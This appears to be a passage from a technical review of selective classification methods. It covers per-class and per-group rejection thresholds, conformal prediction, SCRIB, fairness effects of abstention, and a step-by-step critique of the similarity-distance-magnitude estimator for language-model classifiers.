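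A limit on the error rate for each true class is harder to meet because it depends on several thresholds at once. Suppose the network misclassified two of the four accepted melanomas as moles. Raising the threshold for "melanoma" predictions can't remove these errors. If it rejects one of the two correct melanoma predictions, the error rate among accepted melanomas rises from 2 in 4 to 2 in 3.

Raising the threshold for "mole" predictions could remove the errors. Lowering the threshold for "melanoma" predictions also helps. Suppose a melanoma threshold of 0.60 accepts 20 more predictions, 18 of them correct. The system then accepts 22 of the 50 melanomas and mislabels two of them, or 9%. It also raises two false alarms, but the overall error is still only 1.9%.

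### Softmax thresholds learned from the rejected cases

*Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues, 2022) proposed an early method for setting a softmax threshold for each predicted class. The method requires that no more than about half of the rejected predictions be correct, so that the system does not discard mostly correct answers. It needs no error limit.

The method first rescales the softmax values with a separate temperature for each class. For each class, it then tries the scores of the wrong predictions as thresholds. If a threshold rejects $n$ validation cases and $k$ of them were correct, it passes when

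$$P(\text{Binomial}(n, 0.5) \le k) \le 1-\delta.$$

Among the thresholds that pass, the method picks the one with the highest accuracy on accepted cases. With δ at 5%, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 88.4% to 97.4% at 79.7% coverage. These figures are probably slightly optimistic because they come from the images used to choose the thresholds. A fairer test used 90,000 validation images and 90,000 separate test images from another collection. Accuracy was 93.4% on the validation images and 93.2% on the test images, with coverage of about 72% on both.

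The test is lenient when data are scarce. A threshold that rejects four cases passes even if three of the rejected predictions were correct. The 50% standard also barely reflects how harmful errors are. Chow's rule with a 5% cut-off, for example, rejects even predictions that are 90% likely to be correct. A user with an error limit can keep the separate thresholds but should test the accepted cases instead of the rejected ones.

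### Label-conditional conformal thresholds

Split conformal prediction can also use a separate threshold for each class, an approach that *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) credits to Vovk (2012). The user groups the calibration cases by true class and runs the usual procedure on each group, which gives each class $k$ its own value $q_k$. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label $k$ whose softmax value is at least $1-q_k$.

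The procedure does not need the true class of the new input, because it checks each possible label against that label's own threshold. If new cases of a class are exchangeable with its calibration cases, then

$$P(\text{the set contains } k \mid y=k) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every class } k.$$

In *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026) measured the difference on four two-class collections of chemical compounds, with a target of 90% label coverage.

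| Property predicted | Share of rarer class | Its label coverage, one threshold | Its label coverage, two thresholds | Average set size, one threshold | Average set size, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks an enzyme | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Enters the brain | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05 | 1.26 |
| Triggers a stress response | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12 | 1.49 |
| Fails trials for toxicity | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99 | 1.75 |

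The table shows results for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A neural network that takes molecular structure as input did no better on the brain data. Its label coverage for the rarer class was 63.3% with a single threshold for both classes.

Overall label coverage is a weighted average, so a surplus in the common class offsets a larger shortfall in the rare one. On the brain data, label coverage was 90.2% overall and 98.1% for the common class, which is 7.9 points higher. The common class is 3.26 times as large as the rare one, so coverage for the rare class must be about 7.9 × 3.26 = 25.8 points below the overall figure, close to the measured 25.4. A class that makes up less than 10% of cases could be missing from every prediction set without breaking an overall target of 90%, as nearly happened with the toxic compounds.

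The larger sets mean more rejections. With two classes, an average size of 1.26 means that at least 26% of cases get both labels and go to review. For the toxicity data, the share is at least 75%.

Like overall label coverage, label coverage for each class does not limit the error rate among accepted cases. Suppose a system accepts only cases whose prediction sets contain a single label. Among the sets for 100 melanomas, 30 contain only "melanoma", 60 contain "melanoma" and another label, and 10 contain only a wrong label. Label coverage is 90%, but the system accepts 40 melanomas and mislabels 10 of them, an error rate of 25%.

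The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, and *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (2026) notes that actual label coverage varies more when a class has few calibration cases. With 50 melanomas and a 90% target, the standard rule takes the 46th smallest value, and 43% of calibration sets give label coverage below 90%. The software package ssbc corrects for this in two-class problems and lets users set a separate target and failure probability for each class. With a failure probability of 10%, it takes the 49th value instead, which raises average label coverage to 96% but makes the prediction sets larger.

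*Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) explains that a class with fewer than $1/\alpha - 1$ calibration cases gets an infinite threshold. Every prediction set then contains that class's label. For a 90% target ($\alpha = 0.1$), each class needs at least 9 cases. If a clinic has only 8 malignant examples, every set contains "malignant", and the system can never report a lesion as benign alone.

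### Searching for all thresholds together

SCRIB, the method of Lin and colleagues, limits the error among accepted cases of each true class. The set for an input $x$ contains every class whose softmax value reaches that class's threshold:

$$H(x) = \{k : p_k(x) \ge t_k\}$$

The system rejects the input if the set has more than one label. Suppose the melanoma threshold is 0.05 and the mole threshold is 0.30. A photograph that scores 92% for mole and 8% for melanoma gets both labels, so it goes to a doctor. One that scores 97% for mole and 3% for melanoma gets only the "mole" label, so the system accepts it. Because the melanoma threshold is low, the system accepts "mole" only when the melanoma score is very low, which is how SCRIB limits missed melanomas without knowing the true class.

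The search minimises the share of rejected cases plus a large penalty for each class whose observed error exceeds its limit:

$$\text{loss} = \text{share rejected} + \sum_k \lambda_k \left(\max\{0,\ \text{error}_k - \text{limit}_k\}\right)^2$$

The search changes one threshold at a time and repeats from ten random starting points. The published loss counts only sets with more than one label as rejections, so a user should count empty sets too.

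Lin and colleagues tested SCRIB on four medical datasets, with a limit of 15% per class for the heart recordings and 10% for the others. The table shows the classes' average excess over their limits in percentage points, counting a class within its limit as zero.

| Data | Selection with Guaranteed Risk, overall limit only | Label-conditional conformal | SCRIB with one shared threshold | SCRIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
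| Chest X-rays | 5.7 | 6.4 | 13.7 | 3.7 |
| Sleep (ISRUC) | 8.6 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| Sleep (Sleep-EDF) | 16.9 | 7.2 | 16.3 | 0.9 |
| Heart recordings | 46.2 | 21.6 | 7.7 | 0.9 |

The label-conditional column shows that label coverage for each class does not control the error among accepted cases. SCRIB came much closer to the limits, although its advantage on the X-rays could be due to chance, because that dataset had only 34 COVID-19 images, split between choosing and testing the thresholds.

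SCRIB can also improve the trade-off between overall accuracy and coverage. A shared threshold is the best choice for an overall limit if the softmax values are correct probabilities. But when Lin and colleagues used SCRIB with an overall limit, the area under the accuracy curve for the heart recordings was 0.826, compared with 0.770 for a shared threshold. On the X-rays, the two were almost equal. Separate thresholds probably help when the network is overconfident about some classes and underconfident about others.

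Like the optimistic shortcut for a single threshold, the search only requires the observed error to meet each limit. Lin and colleagues give a bound on the true error, which they note requires cases the search has not used. They skipped this step because their validation sets were large. A clinic with a few hundred cases per class should run the search on part of its labelled data and use the rest to compute an exact binomial bound for each class.

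### Cut-offs at the closest known error

Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024), in *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, proposed a rule that looks much more cautious:

1. For each class, average the softmax vectors of all correct training predictions. The result is the class centroid.
2. Measure how far each misclassified training example lies from the centroid, and take the smallest distance as the cut-off for that class.
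3. Accept a new prediction only if it lies closer to the centroid than the cut-off.

The paper's own results on handwritten digits contradict the expectation that accepted predictions would be 100% accurate, which was based on there being no known error inside the cut-off. For the digits 3, 4 and 9, the closest test error lay inside the training cut-off. For 9, the cut-off was 0.718 and the closest test error was at 0.697.

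A larger problem is that the published distances group errors by true digit, which is unavailable in deployment. The cut-offs for all ten digits lie between 0.685 and 0.725 for a geometric reason. In an error, the true digit has a softmax value of at most 0.5, because another digit has at least as much. The closest such output to a fully confident centroid for that digit splits the probability equally between two digits, at a distance of $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2} = 0.707$. The cut-offs therefore contain almost no information about how reliable the network is on each digit.

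Once deployed, the system can measure only the distance to the centroid of the predicted digit. If the network misclassifies a 3 as an 8 with 99% confidence, the output lies about 1.4 from the centroid of 3 but very close to the centroid of 8, so the system accepts it. A cut-off near 0.7 rejects almost only outputs in which the top digits are nearly tied.

*Explorations of the Softmax Space* (Sikar, Garcez and Weyde, 2025) measures the distance to the predicted class instead. The table shows the share of inputs accepted by a network trained on digits.

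| Cut-off | Digits (training set) | Handwritten letters | Photographs of animals and vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 99.9% | 97.4% | 85.5% |
| 0.3 | 97.2% | 67.2% | 27.2% |
| 0.05 | 91.8% | 38.7% | 3.0% |

Even at a cut-off of 0.05, there was one error for every 632 correct predictions on the digits. The distance is therefore a usable confidence score, but none of these cut-offs removes all errors.

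Any cut-off set at the closest known error also depends on the number of known errors. If a class has $m$ known errors and the next one is exchangeable with them, the next one will be closer than all of them with probability $1/(m+1)$. The digit 0 has 33 known errors, so the chance is 3%. With four errors it is 20%, and with none the rule gives no cut-off. A class with few examples tends to get the loosest cut-off, although the user knows least about it.

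The published rule has no guarantee, but a version based on held-out cases and the distance to the predicted class would have a weak one. With $n$ held-out predictions of a class, the chance that a new prediction of that class is both wrong and accepted would be at most $1/(n+1)$, averaged over calibration sets. Users with held-out cases can get a stronger guarantee by testing a cut-off with the exact binomial bound. Schmaltz's estimator also uses class thresholds, but only inside a region of high reliability.

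### Hospitals and demographic groups

Limits for groups, such as hospitals, are easier to meet than limits for true classes, because the system can usually look up which hospital sent a photograph and apply that hospital's threshold.

Abstaining at the same threshold for all groups can widen the accuracy gap between them. Suppose hospital A sends 900 photographs and hospital B sends 100, and the network is wrong on 5% of A's and 15% of B's. A threshold accepts 800 photographs from A with 8 errors and 50 from B with 10 errors. The overall error falls from 6% to 2.1%, but the error for B rises from 15% to 20%. This happens when the network is confident in most of its errors on B's photographs, for example because B's camera produces misleading images.

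*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that abstention can widen accuracy gaps between groups in real models. The paper calls this failure insidious because average accuracy improves. Abstention worked well for models that were equally accurate on all groups before any rejection, but a user who cannot retrain the network can do little to equalize those accuracies.

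Groups can also differ in how often the system rejects their cases. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that predictive uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups, so their members get fewer automatic answers. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) finds that confidence-based rejection affects small subgroups most. Whether this harms a group depends on what happens after a rejection. Prompt review by a specialist may be better than an automatic answer, but a month on a waiting list is worse.

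*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) measured errors by group on an income-prediction task. When the system rejected uncertain cases, the rate at which it wrongly predicted a low income differed by up to 40 percentage points between groups, with the largest gap between white men and black women. A rule that also rejected predictions at high risk of unfairness reduced the gap to 20 points.

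In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested thresholds for groups of multiple-choice science questions. They grouped the questions as easy, medium or hard according to the model's own confidence and set an error limit of 10%. The calibration set had equal numbers of questions from each group, but half of the test questions were hard.

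| Model | Trials in which one threshold broke the limit | Trials in which group thresholds broke the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% |

Grouping questions by the model's own confidence makes this result more likely, because an increase in hard questions is then an increase in low-confidence ones. When another model's confidence defined the groups, a single threshold still broke the limit in 31% to 39% of trials, compared with 2% to 7% for group thresholds.

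Their full method arranges the groups in a tree, for example all questions, then subjects, then levels of difficulty within a subject. It gives each group its own threshold and splits δ equally among the groups. The system starts with the most specific group. If that group has no valid threshold, or the question fails it, the system tries the next broader group. The method sets each broader group's threshold using only questions that the narrower groups have not accepted, since the threshold will apply only to those questions in use.

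When calibration and testing used the same mix of questions, the method never broke the limit for Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B in 500 trials. But coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. To check how much of the benefit came from accepting fewer questions, Salem and colleagues set a single threshold to the same coverage as the group method and counted how often the worst group exceeded its limit. For Qwen3-4B, this happened in 1.0% of trials with either method. For Llama-3.1-8B, it happened in 2.0% with a single threshold and 2.2% with group thresholds. In these tests, nearly all the protection came from lower coverage. The remaining advantage of group thresholds is that they find a safe level of coverage automatically.

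The guarantee is also weaker than claimed because the method divides δ among the groups but not among the 100 candidate thresholds it tries in each group. This may partly explain why a single threshold broke the limit in 9% to 11% of trials, above the 5% that δ allowed, even when the mix of questions did not change. Salem and colleagues attribute the excess to the small calibration set. Noise from measuring test error on about 586 questions per trial probably contributed too.

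On a harder set of questions, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B were wrong more than 56% of the time. No threshold met the error limit, so the system rejected everything. Salem and colleagues also warn that equal error limits do not produce equal coverage, so a user should monitor error and coverage for every group.

### Classes and groups with too little data

Setting a separate error limit for each group multiplies the number of labelled cases needed. For a 5% limit and a total failure probability of 5%, ten hospitals need 104 error-free accepted cases each, or 1,040 in all. Separate limits for three predicted classes at each hospital create 30 cells that need 125 such cases each, or 3,750 in all. Most of the increase comes from the number of cells, not from the stricter bound on each. Separate limits are therefore worth setting only where a difference in error would change a decision.

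Pooling similar classes reduces the number of calibration cases needed. Clustered conformal prediction, which *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage* (2026) credits to Ding and colleagues (2023), groups classes with similar score distributions and gives each cluster one threshold. Classes with too few cases to assign to a cluster get the overall threshold. Another approach gives more weight to calibration cases whose embeddings lie close to the new input. Pooling makes thresholds more stable, but a cluster's coverage guarantee is an average over its classes, so coverage for a hard class in an easy cluster can still be below the guaranteed level. Coverage can also be too low at a small hospital that uses a threshold set for its whole region.

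For classes with no calibration cases, *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) estimates a threshold from the weights of the network's final layer. Classes whose weights resemble those of many others tend to be easy to confuse and need a more permissive threshold. The method learns this relationship from classes with calibration data, predicts a correction for every class, and applies only about a tenth of it. With the full correction, label coverage for the worst class was 58 percentage points lower.

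On 300 ImageNet classes without calibration cases, the method raised label coverage for the worst class by 5.8 points (confidence interval 0.6 to 11.0). The best of eight existing methods raised it by 1.6 points, which could be chance. On a large collection of plant and animal photographs, the new method gave no improvement. Its guarantee applies only to label coverage averaged over all classes, and the user needs access to the network's final layer. Octadion and colleagues also found that with fewer than about 35 test examples per class, they could not detect an improvement for the worst class from any method, even one that used the test labels, so a user with less data than that cannot tell whether a correction for a rare class works.

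If a predicted class has too little data, the clinic can send every prediction of that class to review, which adds little work when the class is rare. This does not help when the limit applies to a rare true class such as melanoma, because the missed melanomas are among the many "mole" predictions. The clinic then has to label more melanomas or accept fewer "mole" predictions automatically.

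## The similarity-distance-magnitude estimator, step by step

The similarity-distance-magnitude (SDM) estimator combines confidence, distance and agreement with neighbouring examples into one score, then sets a threshold for each class. Schmaltz posted the method in 2025 and published it in 2026 in the *Findings of the ACL*, a computational linguistics series. The vendor's network stays fixed, but the user needs access to its embeddings and labelled cases to train a small extra layer.

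### A small adaptor on a frozen network

The extra layer, or adaptor, turns the network's embedding into a vector of 1,000 numbers and computes a new logit for each class from that vector. These logits replace the network's own, so the system sometimes predicts a different class than the network alone would. In the main experiments, the networks were language models with billions of weights and embeddings of 6,144 or 8,192 numbers. The adaptor had about 6 or 8 million weights.

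The "training set" in this method is the set of labelled cases on which the user trains the adaptor, so the user doesn't need the vendor's training data.

If a vendor's web service doesn't return embeddings, Schmaltz suggests passing the input and the service's answer through a model with public weights and using that model's embeddings. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (Schmaltz, 2025) describes an earlier version of the method that gives the adaptor just seven numbers, built from the probabilities and the stated confidence in the output of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

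### Similarity, distance and magnitude

To compute similarity, $q$, the system sorts the training examples by the distance between their adaptor vectors and that of the new input. Starting from the nearest, it counts examples that the adaptor classified correctly and that belong to the class the adaptor predicts for the new input, stopping at the first example that fails either condition. Suppose the adaptor classifies a photograph as benign. If the three nearest training photographs are benign and correctly classified, and the fourth is a melanoma, $q$ is 3, even if the next hundred are all benign. If the nearest were a melanoma, $q$ would be 0.

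Distance, $d$, is a percentile between 0 and 1, and a large value means that the input is close to the training data. For each true class, the system computes the share of calibration cases that lie farther from their nearest training example than the new input does from its own, leaving out cases with a $q$ of 0. The lowest share over all classes is $d$. If 85% of benign and 80% of malignant calibration cases lie farther away, $d$ is 0.80.

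Taking the lowest share is cautious, but it can penalise a class whose examples are naturally spread out. If benign moles lie close together and melanomas do not, an ordinary melanoma may be farther from its nearest neighbour than almost any benign mole, which makes its $d$ close to 0.

Magnitude is the adaptor's logit for the predicted class. As with softmax, the output depends on how far this logit exceeds the others.

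### One formula for all three

The SDM activation replaces the constant $e$ in the softmax formula with $2+q$ and multiplies each logit $z'_i$ by $d$:

$$\text{SDM}_i = \frac{(2+q)^{d\,z'_i}}{\sum_{c=1}^{C}(2+q)^{d\,z'_c}}$$

When $q = e-2$ (about 0.72) and $d = 1$, this is ordinary softmax. The table gives the output for the predicted class, for two classes with logits of 2 and 0.

| Similarity $q$ | Distance percentile $d$ | Output |
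|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | Ordinary softmax | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 0.998 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.53 |

In the second row, the calculation is $52^{1.6}/(52^{1.6}+1)$, or 557/558. If the input lies farther from the training data than every calibration case of some class, $d$ is 0 and both classes get 0.5, however large the logits are. Softmax does not fall back to equal probabilities in this way on unusual inputs.

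The formula is a form of temperature scaling in which each input has its own temperature. Since $(2+q)^{dz}$ equals $e^{dz\ln(2+q)}$, the activation multiplies the logits by $d\ln(2+q)$ and then applies softmax. The multiplier is 3.16 for the input with $q = 50$ and $d = 0.8$, and 0.07 for the one with $q = 0$ and $d = 0.1$. The predicted class stays the same as long as $d$ is above 0, but the ranking of inputs can change a lot.

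Similarity has to offset the distance factor, because $d$ is often low on ordinary inputs. If all classes have similar distances, half of the ordinary inputs have a $d$ below 0.5. At a $d$ of 0.5, the top logit must exceed the other by 5.9 for softmax to output 95%, but a gap of 1.5 is enough with a $q$ of 50. In Schmaltz's test, softmax with only the distance factor accepted 54% of ordinary film reviews at a threshold of 95%, while the full activation accepted 81%.

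### Training the adaptor

1. Split the labelled cases at random into a training set and a calibration set. Train the adaptor for one pass through the training set with ordinary softmax.
2. Recompute $q$ and $d$ for every training example, ignoring the example's match with itself. Then train for another pass with these values fixed.
3. Repeat step 2 for up to 200 passes in all, and keep the version with the lowest loss on the calibration set, with every class counting equally.
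4. Start again with a new random split and new starting weights. After ten rounds, keep the version with the lowest calibration loss of all.

The loss for an example with true class $y$ is $-\log_{2+q}\text{SDM}_y$. Using base $2+q$ instead of $e$ stops a high similarity from inflating the loss. Suppose the input with a $q$ of 50 and a $d$ of 0.8 is a training example that the adaptor gets wrong. The true class has an output of 0.0018, which gives a loss of 6.3 with natural logarithms but 1.6 in base 52.

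When Schmaltz matched examples by the network's original embeddings instead of the learned vectors, the estimator still met its accuracy target but accepted fewer cases on most datasets.

### Searching for the high-reliability region

An output of 0.998 is not enough for acceptance. The estimator also requires the input to lie in a "high-reliability region", which it finds with a rescaled similarity:

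$$q' = \min\left(q,\ (2+q)^{\text{SDM}_{\hat y}}\right)$$

Here $\text{SDM}_{\hat y}$ is the output for the predicted class. When this output is close to 1, $q'$ usually equals $q$. A lower output reduces $q'$, and a $q$ of 0 always gives a $q'$ of 0.

The search uses the calibration cases with a $q'$ above 0. It starts with the lowest of these $q'$ values as the minimum and keeps every case at or above it. For each true class, the 5th percentile of the outputs for that class becomes the class threshold. If every class threshold is at least 95%, the search stops. Otherwise it raises the minimum to the next value of $q'$ and repeats these steps. A new prediction passes if its $q'$ is at least the minimum and its output is at least the threshold of the predicted class.

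The search found a minimum $q'$ of 52.2 for Phi-3.5, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, on film reviews. The table applies this minimum to five inputs with logits of 2 and 0, assuming that both class thresholds are exactly 95%.

| $q$ | $d$ | Output | $q'$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0 | Reject, $q'$ and output too low |
| 50 | 0.8 | 0.998 | 50 | Reject, $q'$ too low |
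| 60 | 0.8 | 0.999 | 60 | Accept |
| 60 | 0.3 | 0.92 | 45 | Reject, $q'$ and output too low |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.94 | 78 | Reject, output too low |

The system rejects the second input despite its output of 0.998, because 50 agreeing neighbours are slightly too few for the input to fall in the region, though 53 would be enough.

This requirement makes the estimator sensitive to wrong labels. Suppose 5% of training labels are wrong at random and the adaptor predicts the correct class for every example. Each wrong label then counts as a wrong prediction and ends a run. The chance that the nearest 53 examples all have correct labels is $0.95^{53}$, or 7%, so the system would reject about 93% of inputs. With 1% of labels wrong, it would still reject about 41%.

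Rare classes have a similar problem. A class with 50 training examples can't produce a run of 53, so the system would reject every prediction of that class. Schmaltz assumes that each class has about the same number of training examples, which isn't true for a clinic with few melanomas.

### What the class thresholds guarantee

The class thresholds come from label-conditional conformal prediction. When some cases get two labels and go to review, this method does not limit the error rate among the accepted cases. The SDM estimator prevents cases from getting two labels by requiring thresholds of at least 95%, since two outputs that add up to at most 100% cannot both reach 95%.

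Suppose the region contains 100 melanomas and label coverage within it is 95%. The system then accepts 95 of them with the correct label. At worst it accepts the other 5 with a wrong label, which gives a class-conditional accuracy of 95%. If it rejects some of those 5, the accuracy is higher.

The published paper states that thresholds above $1/C$ are enough for this argument, where $C$ is the number of classes. But with four classes, two outputs of 0.30 could both pass such thresholds. A later revision by Schmaltz requires thresholds above 1/2, which is correct. The experiments use 95%, so the mistake does not affect them.

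The argument depends on new cases in the region being exchangeable with the calibration cases in it, but the search weakens this assumption because it chooses the region using calibration labels. Suppose 7% of melanomas in a region truly have outputs below 95%. With 100 calibration melanomas, the region still passes the melanoma check in 29% of calibration sets. The search tries regions until every class passes, so it favours lucky regions, just as the optimistic shortcut favours lucky thresholds.

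The training loop adds a similar bias. Each of the ten rounds has its own random calibration set, so choosing the round with the lowest calibration loss tends to select an easy calibration set. The search then reuses that set.

The search also doesn't require a minimum number of cases. In the software from Reexpress AI, the company where Schmaltz works, the class threshold is a plain percentile without the conformal small-sample correction. If a class has fewer than 20 cases left in the region, the threshold is their lowest output. With 10 cases, this gives an average label coverage of 91% instead of 95%, before accounting for the effect of the search. With 1,000 cases, the shortfall is about 0.1 percentage points.

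In practice, these biases may cause few extra errors, because the guarantee counts every output below the class threshold as a possible error. With two classes, the system accepts an error only if the wrong class has an output of at least 95%. Most cases below the threshold are merely uncertain, and the system rejects them. This overcounting helps explain why accuracy among accepted film reviews was 99% with a target of 95%.

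The slack does not guarantee prediction-conditional accuracy, which also depends on how common each class is. Suppose the region contains 1,000 benign lesions and 20 malignant ones, and the system labels 95% of each class correctly and mislabels the rest. Then 50 of its 69 "malignant" labels are wrong. Schmaltz describes the prediction-conditional part as empirical, based on the requirement that accepted outputs be at least 95%.

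A user can avoid most of these uncertainties by treating the finished estimator as a fixed rule and computing the exact binomial bound for each predicted class from labelled cases not used in training or in the search.

### Film reviews, social-media posts and factual statements

Schmaltz tested the estimator on two binary classification tasks. In the first, the adaptor learned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using 18,000 reviews split between training and calibration. The test sets were 1,583 further reviews and 4,750 social-media posts, which differ from reviews in topic, style and length. The second task was to recognise true statements. Training and calibration used 6,000 sentences built from templates, while the test set was 245 statements generated by a language model and checked by hand.

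The comparison methods accepted a prediction if its softmax value was at least 95%, with or without temperature scaling, or if a conformal method called APS returned a single label. Schmaltz applied them to the original network and to an adaptor trained with ordinary softmax. A Bayesian method replaced the fixed weights in the last layer of a small added network with a distribution over weights. Each cell below gives the share of cases accepted with Phi-3.5, followed by the lowest of four accuracies: the class-conditional and prediction-conditional accuracies for both answers. The target for all four was 95%.

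| Method | Film reviews | Social-media posts | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, softmax | 98%, 86% | 96%, 54% | 97%, 73% |
| Original network, temperature scaling | 90%, 91% | 79%, 58% | 76%, 79% |
| Original network, conformal | 89%, 92% | 77%, 59% | 50%, 82% |
| Adaptor, softmax | 84%, 99% | 9%, 57% | 41%, 40% |
| Adaptor, temperature scaling | 83%, 99% | 7%, 60% | 36%, 38% |
| Adaptor, conformal | 90%, 98% | 32%, 46% | 52%, 26% |
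| Bayesian last layer | 82%, 99% | 7%, 89% | 38%, 35% |
| SDM estimator | 68%, 99% | 1%, 100% | 12%, 100% |

On ordinary film reviews, the estimator was needlessly strict. All the methods with an added layer met the target and accepted more reviews than it did. The SDM adaptor was about 96% accurate on all four measures without rejecting any reviews. Someone with a 5% error limit and a steady supply of similar reviews would lose 32% of the answers by using the estimator, for almost no benefit.

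The results on changed data support the method. On the posts and the statements, every other method fell below the target on at least one measure, often by a wide margin. For example, the softmax adaptor accepted about 20 false statements and classified roughly 12 of them as true with at least 95% confidence. With Phi-3.5, the SDM estimator made no errors on either set.

But the estimator accepted very few cases. It accepted 1% of the 4,750 posts, which could be anywhere from 24 to 71 because the percentage is rounded. With no errors, the upper bound on the error rate at 95% confidence is between 4% (for 71 posts) and 12% (for 24). It also accepted 12% of the 245 statements, or about 29, which gives an upper bound of about 10%. All 29 were true statements that it called true, so the test doesn't measure how reliable its "false" answers would be.

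A fairer comparison would hold coverage equal. The Bayesian method accepted 7% of the posts and was right on 94% of those it accepted. A higher threshold that accepted only 1% might have matched the SDM estimator's accuracy. Salem and colleagues found that most of the protection from group thresholds came from lower coverage, and Schmaltz's experiments do not rule out the same explanation for the SDM estimator. They do show that a weaker classifier did not cause the Bayesian method's failures, because both methods had similar accuracy on the calibration data. Stronger regularisation of the Bayesian method made little difference.

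The experiments also leave out the closest competitors, which are methods that combine softmax confidence with distance, as SIRC does, or search for class thresholds that limit the error among accepted cases, as SCRIB does. The softmax methods that were tested use a fixed threshold of 95% instead of one that passed a test on the calibration set. The results therefore show that the estimator is safer than common practice on these data, but they don't show whether it is safer than a simpler combination of scores with well-chosen thresholds.

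Rejecting changed inputs can also mean rejecting correct answers. On film reviews with shuffled words, the softmax adaptor for Phi-3.5 accepted about a quarter and was right on 97% of those, while the SDM estimator accepted fewer than 1%. On shuffled social-media posts, the softmax adaptor accepted about 4% and was right on 89% of those, so stricter rejection was justified there. The test is artificial, but it shows that the SDM estimator responds to unfamiliarity as well as to likely errors.

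The adaptor may be less accurate on changed data than the network beneath it. With no posts rejected, the original Phi-3.5 classified 76% of them correctly, compared with 59% for the adaptor with ordinary softmax. With temperature scaling, the original network accepted 17% of all posts as positive, and 99% of those predictions were correct. Its negative predictions were much less reliable. A user with some labelled posts could have discovered this and kept the positive predictions, whereas the SDM estimator rejected nearly all of them.

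### When no region qualifies

The minimum $q'$ rose on the harder task, and for Mixtral, a language model with 47 billion parameters, the search found no region for the statements.

| Model and task | Accuracy target | Minimum $q'$ | Accepted, calibration | Accepted, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, film reviews | 95% | 52.2 | 69% | 68% |
| Mixtral, film reviews | 95% | 63.0 | 74% | 74% |
| Phi-3.5, statements | 95% | 95.0 | 31% | 12% |
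| Mixtral, statements | 95% | None | 0% | 0% |
| Mixtral, statements | 94% | 134.0 | 46% | 19% |

The last two columns show that the system accepted almost the same share of test cases as of calibration cases for film reviews, but for the statements the share fell by more than half from calibration to test. A user can see such a drop without labels and treat it as a warning to investigate before trusting the accepted cases.

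Schmaltz interprets the failure to find a region as a sign that the model is too weak, or the data insufficient, for the target accuracy. The calibration results for Mixtral don't support that strong a reading. With a target of 94%, the region accepted 46% of calibration cases, and all four accuracies were between 96% and 100%. So a rule that met 95% on the calibration data existed, but the search at 95% didn't find one. The search tests the 5th percentile of the outputs rather than counting errors, so it doesn't distinguish a confident mistake from an uncertain case that the system would reject.

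Lowering the target until a region appears is also risky. With a 94% target, the system accepted 19% of the test statements, with an overall accuracy of 96%. But it classified only about 10 statements as false and was wrong on 2 of them, and 10 cases are too few to estimate the accuracy of its "false" predictions. Trying several targets also adds another search over the same calibration data.

Mixtral's estimator accepted 2% of the social-media posts, with an accuracy of 95%. The accuracy for negative posts was 94.87%, just under the target, but again too few posts were accepted for the difference to matter.

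### Correcting the distance for sample size

The percentile $d$ comes from a finite calibration set, so it may be too high by chance. The paper's appendix includes a correction that lowers $d$ more when there are few comparable calibration cases. For each true class, Schmaltz counts the calibration cases whose $q'$ is no higher than that of the new input, and takes the smallest count over the classes as the effective sample size, $\hat n$. With α as the error limit, the correction is

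$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\hat n}}, \qquad d_{\text{lower}} = \max(d-\varepsilon,\ 0).$$

The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality bounds how far a whole curve of observed percentiles can lie from the true curve. The system then recomputes the output and $q'$ with $d_{\text{lower}}$ and applies the same minimum and class thresholds.

Consider the accepted input from the earlier table, with a $q$ of 60 and a $d$ of 0.8. The error limit is 5%.

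| Effective sample size | Correction ε | Corrected $d$ | Output | $q'$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.998 | 60 | Accept |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.996 | 60 | Accept |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.955 | 51.5 | Reject |

Schmaltz leaves the correction out of the main experiments, arguing that sampling error was negligible there because the calibration sets were large, but recommends it for applications. In its software comments, Reexpress AI recommends it slightly more narrowly, "in high-risk settings". A medical user should turn it on, since the extra computation is trivial.

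The correction adjusts the distance percentile but leaves the minimum $q'$ and the class thresholds unchanged, so it does not account for the search. The effective sample size also assumes that inputs with a higher $q'$ have a greater number of comparable cases. But the formula counts calibration cases with a *lower* $q'$, which are less like the training data than the new input is. An input with a higher $q'$ than every calibration case would get the largest possible sample size, although no calibration case has such a long run of agreeing neighbours.

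Schmaltz uses the same sample size to estimate how much class-conditional label coverage varies between calibration sets. This calculation assumes a region fixed in advance, so it does not correct for the search either.

Random variation between training runs is another source of error. The earlier version of the method estimated this variation from ten runs and raised the minimum accordingly. The published version drops that step, but the software offers an ensemble that accepts a prediction only if all ten adaptors agree on it and place it in their regions. This is the strictest option and probably the best protection against a lucky split, but it requires ten neighbour searches per input and lowers coverage further.

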